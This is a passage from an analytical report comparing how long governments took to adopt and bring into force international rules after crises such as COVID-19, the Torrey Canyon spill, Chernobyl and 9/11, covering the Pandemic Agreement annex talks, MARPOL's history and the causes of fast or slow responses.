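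Later progress has been uneven. Xiao, Khut and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities*, studied how Western Pacific countries scored themselves on these capacities. The regional average rose from 68% in 2021 to 72% in 2022, then fell to 66% in 2023. Some countries may have judged their own systems more strictly after COVID-19, so the fall does not necessarily mean that those systems got worse.

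WHO has arranged visits by outside experts since 2016, but only to countries that invite them. Aviation had a similar voluntary scheme before September 2001, and ICAO later replaced it with mandatory audits. Neither the Ebola epidemic nor COVID-19 has led governments to make the WHO visits mandatory.

### Two responses to COVID-19

| Event | Date | Time since the emergency declaration |
|---|---|---|
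| WHO declares an international emergency | 30 January 2020 | |
| The Assembly sets up a body to negotiate a treaty | 1 December 2021 | 1 year 10 months |
| The Assembly shortens the wait for future amendments | 28 May 2022 | 2 years 4 months |
| The shorter wait takes effect | 31 May 2024 | 4 years 4 months |
| The Assembly adopts amendments to the Regulations | 1 June 2024 | 4 years 4 months |
| The Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement | 20 May 2025 | 5 years 4 months |
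| The amendments take effect for most states | 19 September 2025 | 5 years 8 months |
| Governments miss the deadline for the annex | May 2026 | 6 years 4 months |
| The new deadline for the annex | May 2027 | 7 years 4 months |

In March 2021 the leaders of more than 20 countries called for a pandemic treaty, and that December a special session of the Assembly agreed to negotiate one. A separate group began work on the Regulations in 2022, and governments sent it more than 300 proposed amendments.

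The International Health Regulations were the natural place for changes to reporting and detection, but many governments wanted a separate treaty for wider questions, such as preventing pandemics and sharing vaccines. The treaty needs ratification, unlike amendments to the Regulations.

The 2024 amendments create a new alert level, the "pandemic emergency", above the existing international emergency. They specify in more detail what each country's health system must be able to do, and add prevention to these requirements. Developing countries had complained that they waited months for COVID-19 vaccines while richer countries bought most of the early supply, so the amendments now require WHO to help countries obtain medical products in an emergency. A committee of states will oversee how governments apply the Regulations.

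These amendments took twice as long to adopt as the revision after SARS. In 2003 governments could draw on eight years of preparatory work, whereas the treaty negotiators had none. About two thirds of the time between the emergency declaration and the adoption of the Pandemic Agreement came after governments had set up the negotiating body. After the Titanic and Chernobyl, most of the delay came before talks began. The pressure had also eased by the end, because WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency over in May 2023, a year before governments adopted the amendments and two years before they adopted the treaty.

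### How governments shortened the wait for amendments

In 2022 the Assembly changed the procedure for amending the Regulations. Until then, an amendment took effect 24 months after WHO notified its members, and a government had 18 months to reject it. The Assembly cut these periods to 12 and 10 months. The United States was among the governments that proposed the change.

The change itself had to go through the old two-year procedure and came into force on 31 May 2024. The Assembly adopted the larger set of amendments the following day. WHO notified governments of those amendments on 19 September 2024, and they took effect exactly a year later. Under the old rule, they would have taken effect in September 2026.

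The gap between adoption and entry into force fell from almost 25 months for the 2005 revision, which followed SARS, to between 15 and 16 months for the text adopted in 2024. This saved about nine months rather than the full 12 because WHO took three and a half months to notify its members in 2024, compared with about three weeks in 2005.

States can shorten a lag when they want to, at least where they have already agreed to be bound by changes unless they object. But this reform removed only part of the wait before amendments take effect. It did not shorten the four years and four months that governments took to agree on the amendments.

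The shorter periods adopted in 2022 gave governments less time to consult their parliaments. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected the change, so the longer periods still applied to them. New Zealand's new coalition government said it wanted time to consider whether the change was in the national interest. Governments can still opt out under the shorter procedure. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, arguing that they threatened its sovereignty.

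### The dispute over pathogens and vaccines

Negotiators left the most difficult subject of the Pandemic Agreement to an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). Under this system, countries that discover a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and genetic data, and companies that use them would share the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines in exchange. The agreement already sets a target for participating manufacturers to make 20% of their production available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The annex has to specify who must sign up and when.

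Governments had faced the same problem before. Around the beginning of 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it feared that companies would use them to make vaccines it couldn't afford. WHO's members took until 2011 to agree on a system for pandemic influenza, in which manufacturers sign contracts with WHO. The new annex would have to set up something similar for many kinds of pathogen.

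Two proposals were under consideration in July 2026, differing over who would control the material. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, explains that both would use a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, binding contracts, and a permanent identifier for each sample so that others could trace its origin.

If a laboratory in Kenya found a new virus, the samples and raw genetic data would stay with Kenya or a regional institution under the African countries' proposal. A manufacturer would have to accept terms of access and sign a contract with WHO before using them. The European Union's proposal would rely more on existing laboratories and databases, with different conditions for different kinds of access.

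Governments also disagree about when users of samples should have to promise something in return. In December 2025 more than 80 states, mostly developing countries, submitted draft contracts that would attach obligations to access from the start. The EU and other industrialized countries replied that strict terms for early research could slow it, burden small companies and encourage users to get samples elsewhere. African negotiators suspect that obligations left for later may never come. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, quotes Algeria's delegate as rejecting "access by design and benefit by convenience".

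Both sides may be overestimating how much bargaining power the samples provide. Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that controlling access to a pathogen gives little leverage, because a company can often get the pathogen or its genetic sequence from another source. In January 2020 scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus online, and companies began designing vaccines within days without a sample from China. Love would instead attach the obligations to the approval and sale of pandemic products, because a government can easily tell when a company wants to sell something. In November 2026 Pakistan's delegate answered a similar argument by saying, in effect, that finding data somewhere is different from having timely and lawful access to it, and that countries will share more readily if they can see what they get back.

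Love's proposal looks easier to enforce, but it would need the governments of large markets to impose conditions on manufacturers, and several of those governments have resisted broad obligations in the current talks. It would also give a country that finds a new virus little reason to share it quickly.

### Missed deadlines for the annex

Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex to the pandemic agreement in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2026. In February WHO's director general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, was still confident that they would, according to HealthTimes' *WHO member states advance key annex to pandemic agreement* (2026). WHO (2026) announced that the March talks had ended without agreement and that another week of talks would follow in late April. Those talks also failed to produce an agreement. On 22 May the Assembly gave the negotiators another year, with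 the option of a special session in late 2026 if they finished early. Buder reported in July that negotiators thought this unlikely.

Opinions differ on whether the delay matters. In September, Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported concern from a negotiator of the main agreement. But Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reported that some delegations at that month's meeting saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake. They were still discussing basic questions, such as which laboratories and databases should take part and what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential.

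The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. Governments reaffirmed the target of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). They had announced no breakthrough by early December.

States could begin to sign and ratify the Pandemic Agreement after the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement would take effect 30 days after the 60th ratification (WHO, 2026). WHO's only earlier treaty of this kind, the tobacco convention of 2003, needed 40 ratifications and took effect 21 months after its adoption. If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027 and ratification takes as long as it did for tobacco, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029, a force lag of about nine years. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that governments meet the new deadline and that 60 ratifications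 take no longer than 40 did.

### The United States leaves WHO

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO and to stop negotiating the Pandemic Agreement and the amendments to the Regulations. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The United States had been one of WHO's largest funders, and several of the companies that would make vaccines in a pandemic are based there.

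The remaining members still adopted the Pandemic Agreement four months after Trump ordered the withdrawal. In the committee vote, 124 countries were in favour, none was against and 11 abstained. The withdrawal also does not seem to be the main cause of the delay since then, because the dispute over the annex is largely between developing countries and rich countries other than the US, especially in Europe.

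The absence of the United States could still make the agreement less useful. An American company could choose to sign a contract with WHO, but the agreement would not require its government to encourage this. In an emergency, the US government might also supply its own population first with vaccines made in the United States. If the annex attached obligations to sales instead, as Love suggests, other governments could impose them on American companies that wanted to sell in their markets, even if the United States had not joined.

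## The Torrey Canyon oil spill of 1967 and the MARPOL convention

On 18 March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, and its oil fouled beaches in Britain and France. Governments adopted MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, just over six and a half years later, and it took effect sixteen and a half years after the accident. After the tankers Erika and Prestige sank in 1999 and 2002, governments amended MARPOL, and each amendment took effect less than three years after the sinking that prompted it. Much of the difference comes from tacit acceptance, which lets an amendment bind every state unless enough of them object. But governments also agreed on the later texts much faster, which tacit acceptance does not explain.

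### From the grounding to MARPOL

| Event | Date | Time since the grounding |
|---|---|---|
| The Torrey Canyon runs aground | 18 March 1967 | |
| The shipping organization's Council holds an emergency session | 4–5 May 1967 | 7 weeks |
| Its Assembly calls a conference on oil pollution from accidents | 28 November 1968 | 1 year 8 months |
| The conference adopts conventions on intervention and liability | November 1969 | 2 years 8 months |
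| Another conference adopts MARPOL | 2 November 1973 | just over 6½ years |
| The liability convention enters into force | 19 June 1975 | 8 years 3 months |
| A third conference adopts the 1978 Protocol | 17 February 1978 | 10 years 11 months |
| MARPOL enters into force, as changed by the Protocol | 2 October 1983 | 16½ years |
| MARPOL's rules on liquid chemicals take effect | 6 April 1987 | 20 years |

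The Torrey Canyon was carrying 119,328 tons of crude oil to Wales, according to i-law's *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*, and a Liberian inquiry blamed the master's negligence. Britain called the emergency session at IMO, then known as the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), and officials from 16 countries attended. Britain's suggestions included traffic lanes, speed limits and new rules on tanker design (Reuters, *Shipping officials from 16 nations meet to draft new tanker laws*, 1967). By the end of June, IMCO had a new Legal Committee and a programme of 18 expert studies, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1967).

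IMCO acted fastest on the legal questions. In its *Convening of a Conference on "Torrey Canyon" Matters* (1968), the Assembly set aside three weeks in November 1969 for a conference in Brussels, which produced two conventions. One allows a coastal state to act against a foreign ship on the high seas if an accident threatens its coast with oil. The other makes it easier for victims to claim compensation. Rares explains in *Ships that changed the law* that victims previously had to find a court with jurisdiction and a law that applied, and that the shipowner could often limit what it paid. Rares calls the response swift, which is fair if one counts only the time to adoption. According to *Toward Compatible International and Domestic Regimes of Civil Liability for Oil Pollution* (1975), the liability convention did not enter into force until June 1975, and the United States had still not ratified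 it.

Preventing pollution took longer, partly because governments set out to tackle routine discharges from tankers, a much larger problem than shipwrecks. After delivering its cargo, a tanker would fill some tanks with sea water as ballast, wash out others, and pump the oily mixture into the sea. Mitchell (1995) estimates in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil Into the Ocean* that about 0.4% of the cargo was left clinging to the tanks, or 400 tons on an average tanker's voyage. If crews discharged all of it, 300 such voyages would release as much oil as the Torrey Canyon carried.

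A 1954 convention, OILPOL, already restricted these discharges, but Baird Maritime's *What life was like before MARPOL* recalls that it seemed to make little difference to the beaches. In 1969 IMCO's Assembly decided to hold a conference on a replacement. Delegates from 71 countries met in London in October 1973, according to Williams (1976), and adopted MARPOL in less than four weeks. It had separate annexes for oil, liquid chemicals, harmful packaged goods, sewage and garbage.

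### Why the 1973 text stalled

MARPOL could take effect only after 15 states that together had at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage had ratified it, according to *Prevention of pollution from ship* (2017). By the end of 1976, only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had done so, and together they had less than 1% of the tonnage.

By the end of 1974, 15 states had signed MARPOL, including Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, according to ECOLEX's *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships*. None of the 15 had ratified it when governments met again in February 1978.

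A lower threshold for entry into force would have achieved very little, because the states with large fleets were holding back for other reasons. If MARPOL had needed only three ratifications, as the Chernobyl conventions did, it would have entered into force in May 1977, a year after the third ratification, but only for three countries with hardly any tankers.

One reason for the delay was the annex on liquid chemicals. A state could decline the annexes on packaged goods, sewage and garbage, but it had to accept both the oil and chemicals annexes. The chemicals annex covers some 250 substances. Ships have to leave their residues at facilities on shore until the remainder is dilute enough to discharge at sea, according to IMO's *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL)*. Ports would have had to pay for those facilities, and few governments had solved the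 technical problems. These problems were "a major obstacle" for some states, according to IMO's history, quoted in a note by IEADB, a database of environmental agreements.

The oil rules were difficult too. They required large new tankers to have segregated ballast tanks, which hold only sea water. These tanks prevent oily discharges but leave less room for cargo. Baird Maritime adds that negotiators had to write specifications for oil-measuring equipment that no manufacturer had yet invented, and that many ports had nowhere to put oily waste.

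The optional annex on garbage entered into force at the end of 1988, and the one on packaged goods in 1992. The one on sewage took until September 2003, almost thirty years after its adoption. If the conference had made the sewage annex compulsory, the rules on oil might also have been delayed until then.

### The 1978 Protocol and American pressure

A series of tanker accidents in the winter of 1976–77, many of them in or near American waters, restarted the process. The best known was the grounding of the Argo Merchant off Massachusetts in December 1976. Three months later, Carter (1977) announced in *Oil Pollution of the Oceans Message to the Congress* new American rules for every tanker above 20,000 tons that called at a US port, whatever its flag. Within five years, new tankers would need double bottoms, and all tankers would need segregated ballast, backup radar and better emergency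 steering. The Coast Guard would board each foreign tanker at least once a year and could turn it away.

President Carter sent MARPOL to the Senate and asked for an international conference to be held in late 1977. It opened in London on 6 February 1978, less than eleven months after his request. IMCO had taken four years to convene the 1973 conference after deciding to hold it.

The 1978 conference could not use MARPOL's tacit acceptance procedure to amend it because the 1973 convention was not yet in force. Governments instead adopted a protocol that absorbed the whole convention and changed the terms for joining. A state could now accept the oil annex straight away, and the chemicals annex would not bind it until at least three years after the Protocol took effect. This let governments start with the oil rules, which they were closer to accepting, without abandoning the chemicals rules.

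The Protocol also tightened the oil rules. It required ballast tanks to be placed where a collision or grounding was most likely to damage the hull, so that an accident would spill less cargo. The United States had asked for compulsory double bottoms, but the Protocol did not require them.

American pressure probably explains why the conference met so soon. The US rules would have applied to foreign ships anyway, so other governments had a reason to prefer a common standard they could help write. However, *Doing something about oil spills* describes how a domestic dispute between environmentalists and critics of unilateral rules made US policy fluctuate.

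It is harder to credit the United States with the ratifications, because they took so long. Britain ratified in May 1980, Norway that July, West Germany in January 1982 and Italy on 1 October 1982. MARPOL took effect after a fixed waiting period of twelve months. Governments took more than four and a half years to provide the ratifications needed even without the chemicals rules, so those rules can't have been the only obstacle. European governments also had a fresh reason to act, since the Amoco Cadiz was wrecked off Brittany a month after the conference.

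### Three later spills

By the time the Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska in 1989, MARPOL was in force and governments could amend it by tacit acceptance. The table includes the accidents of 1976–77 for comparison, with time counted from the grounding of the Argo Merchant.

| Accident | Date | Text adopted | Entry into force | Adoption lag | Force lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torrey Canyon | 18 March 1967 | 2 November 1973 | 2 October 1983 | just over 6½ years | 16½ years |
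| Argo Merchant and others | 15 December 1976 | 17 February 1978 | 2 October 1983 | 1 year 2 months | 6 years 10 months |
| Exxon Valdez | 24 March 1989 | 6 March 1992 | 6 July 1993 | 2 years 11 months | 4 years 3 months |
| Erika | 12 December 1999 | 27 April 2001 | 1 September 2002 | 1 year 4 months | 2 years 9 months |
| Prestige | 13 November 2002 | 4 December 2003 | 5 April 2005 | 1 year 1 month | 2 years 5 months |

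After the Exxon Valdez spill, the US Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required new tankers to have double hulls. A double hull puts a gap, up to two metres wide on a large tanker, between the cargo and the sea, so that a shallow gash does not reach the oil. The IMO then made double hulls compulsory for most new tankers ordered from 6 July 1993, and required existing large tankers to comply within 25 or 30 years of delivery (IMO, 1992).

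The IMO rules allowed an alternative, the mid-deck tanker. A horizontal deck keeps the pressure of the oil in the lower tanks below that of the sea outside, so if the bottom tears, water should flow in instead of oil flowing out. No such ship existed. According to Maritime Reporter (1992), an industry magazine, the Coast Guard reserved its position partly because the United States wanted proof that the design worked before IMO accepted it.

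The Erika broke up off France in December 1999. IMO responded mainly by bringing forward the deadlines for existing tankers. MarineLink reported that IMO moved a committee session to April 2001 to save time. According to a notice on AustLII, a legal database, September 2002 was the earliest date on which MARPOL allowed the change to take effect. IMO's website now gives September 2003, but this must be a mistake, because IMO's resolution, *Amendments to the Annex of the Protocol of 1978*, gives 1 September 2002.

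The Prestige sank off Spain in November 2002. By April 2003, the European Commission and the European Union's 15 member states had proposed still earlier deadlines and a ban on carrying heavy oil in single-hull tankers. IMO discussed the proposal in July and arranged an extra session for December.

Most of the text was ready by that session, but governments still disagreed on some points. IMO's *Consideration and Adoption of Amendments to MARPOL 73/78* records that Japan supported the plan in principle but warned that an immediate ban would disrupt some countries' oil trade. Delegates also disagreed about what counted as heavy oil. Many wanted a definition that would cover the cargoes of the Erika, the Prestige and an earlier wreck, the Nakhodka. The Nakhodka's oil was dense but not very viscous, so a rule requiring both properties would have missed it. For fuel oil, the final text requires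 only one of them. A working group settled the remaining disputes in two days, with exemptions for some ships carrying moderately heavy crude and for some domestic trade.

### What tacit acceptance changed

All three later amendments took effect sixteen months after adoption, with ten months for objections and six for preparation. MARPOL itself had taken effect nine years and eleven months after adoption. The response to the Erika was almost fourteen years shorter than the response to the Torrey Canyon. Governments saved about eight and a half of those years after adoption and the other five or so before it, when tacit acceptance had no direct effect.

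The accidents of 1976–77 are a better comparison. Governments adopted the 1978 Protocol in fourteen months, about as quickly as the amendments after the Erika and Prestige. But the Protocol needed ratification and took another five years and seven months to enter into force. The wait for ratification therefore explains nearly all of the difference in how long the rules took to enter into force. The comparison is still slightly unfair, because states were accepting the whole 1973 convention with the Protocol, not just new rules for tankers.

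OILPOL was already in force when the Torrey Canyon ran aground, but having a treaty to amend was not enough by itself. Governments agreed on amendments in 1969 and 1971, but these needed explicit acceptance under the old procedure, and the 1973 conference put much of the material into MARPOL. After 1983, it helped that MARPOL covered most of the world's shipping and had a faster amendment procedure. By December 2003 its parties accounted for 96% of the world's tonnage, according to IMO's *Decisions on Thursday, 4 December 2003* (2003).

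The lack of a workable design explains less of the delay in requiring double hulls than one might expect. Engineers had offered one for years before governments agreed to make shipowners pay for it. *Oil Transportation by Tankers*, a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, discussed double bottoms and double hulls in the 1970s, and President Carter demanded double bottoms in 1977. IMO did not require double hulls until 1992.

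Having a rule already in place mattered more. After the Exxon Valdez, IMO had to decide how wide the gap between the hulls should be, which ships to cover and which alternatives to allow. After the Erika, it could mostly change the years in a timetable. The same was true of compensation. IMO raised the limits on payments to victims by 50% in October 2000, ten months after the Erika sank, according to its *Tanker safety*, while the original liability convention, adopted in Brussels, had taken two years and eight months. But governments can also agree on a new text quickly, as they did with the long security code for ships and ports, which they adopted in fifteen months.

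IMO responded quickly to the loss of the Erika, mainly by moving up an existing timetable for retiring single-hull tankers, but this only partly addressed the cause. French and Maltese investigators found that age, corrosion, poor maintenance and inadequate surveys had all contributed to the ship's failure. The faster phase-out would remove many old ships, but double-hull tankers can also corrode if they are neglected. IMO also tightened inspections.

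### Threats to act alone

Each of the faster agreements came after a large oil importer moved to set its own rules. The 1978 conference came eleven months after Carter's announcement. IMO adopted the double-hull rules about a year and a half after the Oil Pollution Act. Oil & Gas Journal's *Tanker Industry Progressing in Clearing Up Operations* said the act had "defied worldwide thinking on tanker safety". After the Prestige spill, the EU closed its ports to single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil. That ban took effect in October 2003, and IMO agreed on a worldwide ban six weeks later.

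TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, says the United States and Europe largely prompted the switch to double hulls. This seems right, because a tanker that can't enter American or European ports loses much of its business, whatever its own government thinks, so flag states gain little by blocking a common rule. Several delegations also argued in December 2003 that separate regional rules would not solve a worldwide problem.

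Russia objected to the tactic. When IMO adopted the Prestige amendments, its delegate insisted that no party could use them to turn ships away before they took effect in April 2005. Pressure influenced the timing of the rules more than their content. The United States failed to get double bottoms required in 1978, and it reserved its position on the 1992 and 2003 amendments.

The effects of spills and of threats to act alone are hard to separate, because a country usually makes such a threat after oil has reached its own coast. The Torrey Canyon case suggests that a spill by itself is not enough to produce a quick agreement. The oil polluted two influential countries, but the British proposals reported by Reuters were all for international measures, and MARPOL took more than six years to negotiate. This is only one case, and the 1973 conference also covered sewage, garbage and chemicals,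 which may have slowed the negotiations.

### How long single-hull tankers stayed in service

The short lags before the rules entered into force are a poor guide to when the ships changed. IMO phased in double hulls slowly because shipyards could not convert or replace the whole fleet at once without severely disrupting trade, according to IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers*.

Under the 1992 rules, a large crude oil tanker delivered in 1988 with a single hull and protected ballast tanks could sail until 2018. The Erika amendments let it sail only until 2014, and only if it passed a special inspection. IMO's *Amendments To Regulation 13g, Addition Of New Regulation 13h*, adopted after the Prestige spill, set the deadline at 2010, though the ship's own government could extend it to 2013 if the ship passed inspection. Together, the Erika and Prestige spills shortened the ship's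 permitted life by eight years, or five with the extension.

The last general deadline for phasing out single-hull tankers was 2010, with extensions possible until 2015. According to NOAA's *A Final Farewell to Oil Tankers with Single Hulls* (2014), the phase-out in American waters ended on 1 January 2015, almost 26 years after the Exxon Valdez ran aground.

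## Why some responses were faster than others

Governments took 17 days to adopt the fastest response in the six cases and more than nine years to adopt the slowest. The table lists the main responses in order of adoption lag.

| Shock | Response | Adoption lag | Force lag | Application lag | Legal route | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 11, 2001 | Resolution 1373 | 17 days | 17 days | not dated | Security Council decision | Outlaw terrorist financing |
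| Chernobyl, 1986 | Conventions on warning and assistance | 5 months | 6 and 10 months | cannot be dated | Treaties needing three consents | Warn others, answer requests for help |
| September 11, 2001 | Airport security audits | 9 months | no separate date | about 4¼ years | Council decision | Be audited |
| September 11, 2001 | Ship and port security code | 1 year 3 months | 2 years 10 months | 2 years 10 months, on paper | Tacit acceptance | Write and follow security plans |
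| SARS, 2003 | Revised health regulations | 2 years 2 months | 4 years 3 months | over 11 years 8 months | Binding unless a state objects | Report outbreaks, build detection systems |
| Lehman's collapse, 2008 | Basel III | 2 years 3 months | none | about 5¼ years | Non-binding standard | Make banks hold more capital |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Amended health regulations | 4 years 4 months | 5 years 8 months | too early to date | Binding unless a state objects | Strengthen health systems |
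| COVID-19, 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | 5 years 4 months | not in force | not in force | Treaty needing 60 ratifications | Share samples and vaccines |
| Iraq's programme, 1991 | Model Additional Protocol | 6 years | differs by state | at least 17 years 10 months | Protocol that each state may accept | Disclose more, admit inspectors |
| Torrey Canyon, 1967 | MARPOL | just over 6½ years | 16½ years | not dated | Treaty needing half the world's tonnage | Re-equip ships and ports |
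| Chernobyl, 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | just over 8 years | about 10½ years | not dated | Treaty needing 22 ratifications | Regulate and assess reactors |
| Lehman's collapse, 2008 | Final Basel III package | about 9¼ years | none | about 16¼ years | Non-binding standard | Limit banks' use of their own models |

Six explanations for a fast response come up repeatedly: an organization already existed, a draft or model was ready, states' obligations were light, the text needed no ratification, the harm crossed borders, or few countries took part. None fits every case. A draft or model prepared before the crisis best explains quick adoption. The legal route, including whether ratification is needed, mainly affects how long a text takes to come into effect after adoption, and the burden of the obligations mainly affects how long states take to carry them out.

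Twelve responses are too few to separate six causes, particularly when several responses follow the same shock. Three more cases help a little.

### Oil, ozone and the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers cut output and stopped selling oil to the United States, the Netherlands and a few other countries. The price exporters charged rose from $2.59 to $11.65 a barrel by January 1974. Most industrial countries belonged to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which had a plan for sharing oil in an emergency. But the plan covered only European members and needed a unanimous decision to start, so nobody formally proposed using it, according to a history published by the International Energy Agency (IEA).

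The US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, proposed a joint energy group in December 1973. Ministers from 13 countries met in Washington in February, and officials negotiated in Brussels from March. On 18 November 1974, 13 months after the embargo began, governments signed the treaty that set out the new agency's powers. The treaty entered into force on 19 January 1976, but governments applied it provisionally from the day they signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on an International Energy Program*. The treaty required members to store oil and share it in an emergency. The agency's staff could trigger the sharing, and only a large majority of members could stop it, whereas under the OECD plan a single government could have blocked it.

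In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted a research plan in 1977 and decided in 1981 to draft a convention, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. Governments adopted this convention in Vienna in March 1985. It provided for research and monitoring but did not require cuts in CFCs.

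Two months later, on 16 May 1985, British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica. Formal talks on cutting CFCs began in December 1986 and took nine months, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, two years and four months after the scientists' paper, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin credits the ozone hole with spurring governments on, and it probably did. But Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks* points out that the Vienna Convention had already given UNEP the power to start talks on a protocol, so governments might have agreed on one anyway, perhaps later or with smaller cuts.

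In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. Eight months later, on 20 June 1963, they agreed to set up a hotline, a direct link for written messages between their capitals. On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It took effect on 10 October, just under a year after the crisis. The three governments had been negotiating about nuclear tests since 1958, and the United States and Britain had put forward a draft partial ban two months before the crisis. The treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect and had held up the earlier talks.

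### An organization that already exists

An existing organization adopted the text or convened the conference in every row of the table. Having an organization already in place cannot explain why the same organization was sometimes fast and sometimes slow. The IAEA's members took five months to agree on accident warnings, six years on inspections and eight years on reactor safety.

Governments have also managed without an existing organization. Three governments negotiated the test ban directly, and the 13 countries that met after the Titanic sank had no shipping organization to turn to. The oil importers designed a new agency in just over a year, though they saved time by placing it within the OECD, which already had offices, legal status and experienced staff.

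The Option Space, a newsletter about the international politics of AI, argues that without the IAEA the Chernobyl conventions would probably have taken years. Neither Cold War bloc would have trusted a conference called by the other, and few other bodies had both nuclear experts and treaty lawyers. That estimate is plausible, since experts from 62 countries had to negotiate the text.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, one of the newsletter's supporting examples, took about 31 years from a UN proposal in 1949 to entry into force in 1980. The newsletter gives 20 years because it uses 1969, the year governments adopted the convention, as the date of entry into force. The correct figure makes treaty-making look even slower, but a general code on treaties is a poor comparison for a promise to report accidents, and the newsletter acknowledges that the convention was more complex.

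### A draft or model at hand

Most of the fast responses started from an existing text or a working model. The Chernobyl drafters had the IAEA's guidelines, ICAO had its safety audits, and the Security Council took much of resolution 1373 from a 1999 convention. The SARS revision, Basel III, the Montreal Protocol and the test ban also built on earlier drafts or agreements. The negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement and the drafters of the inspection protocol that followed the discoveries in Iraq had much less to start from.

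Having a text ready beforehand does not explain the speed of every response. Two were fast with little prepared in advance. IMO's members wrote most of the ship and port security code within fifteen months of the September 11 attacks, and the oil importers had only a flawed sharing plan to work from. Other responses were slow despite an existing text. Governments had an oil pollution convention from 1954 when the Torrey Canyon ran aground, but still took more than six years to adopt MARPOL. The Basel Committee took seven years to get from its 2010 text to the final package.

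Preparation also takes time, and a count that starts at the shock leaves this out.

| Response | From shock to adoption | From start of preparation to adoption | Preparation counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl conventions | 5 months | 4 years 7 months | The IAEA board's request for a study, 1982 |
| Partial test ban | just over 9 months | almost 5 years | The first test-ban talks, 1958 |
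| SARS revision | 2 years 2 months | 10 years | The request for new rules, 1995 |
| Montreal Protocol | 2 years 4 months | about 6 years | UNEP's decision to draft a convention, 1981 |

In these four cases, much of the delay came before the shock. A government that wants to respond quickly to a future crisis therefore has good reason to start drafting now, but these cases do not prove that the drafts made the responses faster. Governments tend to finish drafts on subjects where they already nearly agree, and that agreement would have made them quicker anyway.

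### Light and costly duties

The response to Chernobyl is the best evidence that countries agree faster on light duties. They promised to warn each other of accidents much sooner than they agreed on reactor safety rules, although both agreements followed the same disaster and were made in the same organization. Airport audits, which added no new security standards, also fit this pattern. So does the Pandemic Agreement, whose unfinished part would require companies to hand over vaccines.

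But governments have also adopted demanding obligations quickly. The UN Security Council passed Resolution 1373, which required every state to change its laws on terrorism and finance, 17 days after the September 11 attacks. Within 13 months of the 1973 oil embargo, oil-importing countries promised to store large amounts of oil and share it during shortages. The Montreal Protocol required cuts in widely used chemicals.

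The speed of a response may depend more on who bears the burden than on how large it is. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) reports that the United States drafted most of resolution 1373 and had nothing to change at home, while the consequences were most severe in smaller developing countries. Most of those countries had no vote on it. The oil importers paid for their own stocks, but they would also benefit from them in the next embargo.

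Replacing CFCs had become less expensive by the time governments agreed to protect the ozone layer. The newsletter The Option Space reports that the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable alternatives to CFCs and began to support regulation. *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* notes that the United States had banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, so the newsletter overstates its case when it says the industry had successfully lobbied against regulation for ten years.

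Cost has a clearer effect on how quickly measures are put into practice. The oil treaty at first required stocks equal to 60 days of imports. In November 1976 the members decided to raise this to 90 days from January 1980, more than six years after the embargo, and to build up the stocks gradually so that their own buying would not disrupt the market (IEA). In 1987 a few members still had not met their obligations. Detection systems for epidemics and larger capital buffers for banks also took years to build. The ship and port code is an exception because it was put into practice quickly despite its cost, if approved security plans are good evidence of security.

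### Routes without ratification

Skipping ratification saves time only after governments have agreed on a text. The amendments to the health regulations after COVID-19 needed no ratification, but governments still took more than four years to adopt them.

A procedure that binds states unless they object makes the wait between adoption and entry into force predictable, but a treaty can take effect sooner if governments are eager to ratify it. The procedure's effect on this wait is therefore less simple than the contrast between MARPOL and its later amendments suggests. Under this procedure, the ship and port code took about 19 months to take effect, and the SARS revision almost 25. Several treaties that needed ratification or similar consent were faster. The first Chernobyl convention took one month, the test ban two, the oil treaty 14 and the Montreal Protocol between 15 and 16.

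A demanding threshold does not always cause a long wait. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, but it took effect on the earliest date its text allowed because the main users of CFCs were ready to ratify. MARPOL had a similar kind of threshold and did not take effect for almost ten years, because the states with large fleets were not ready.

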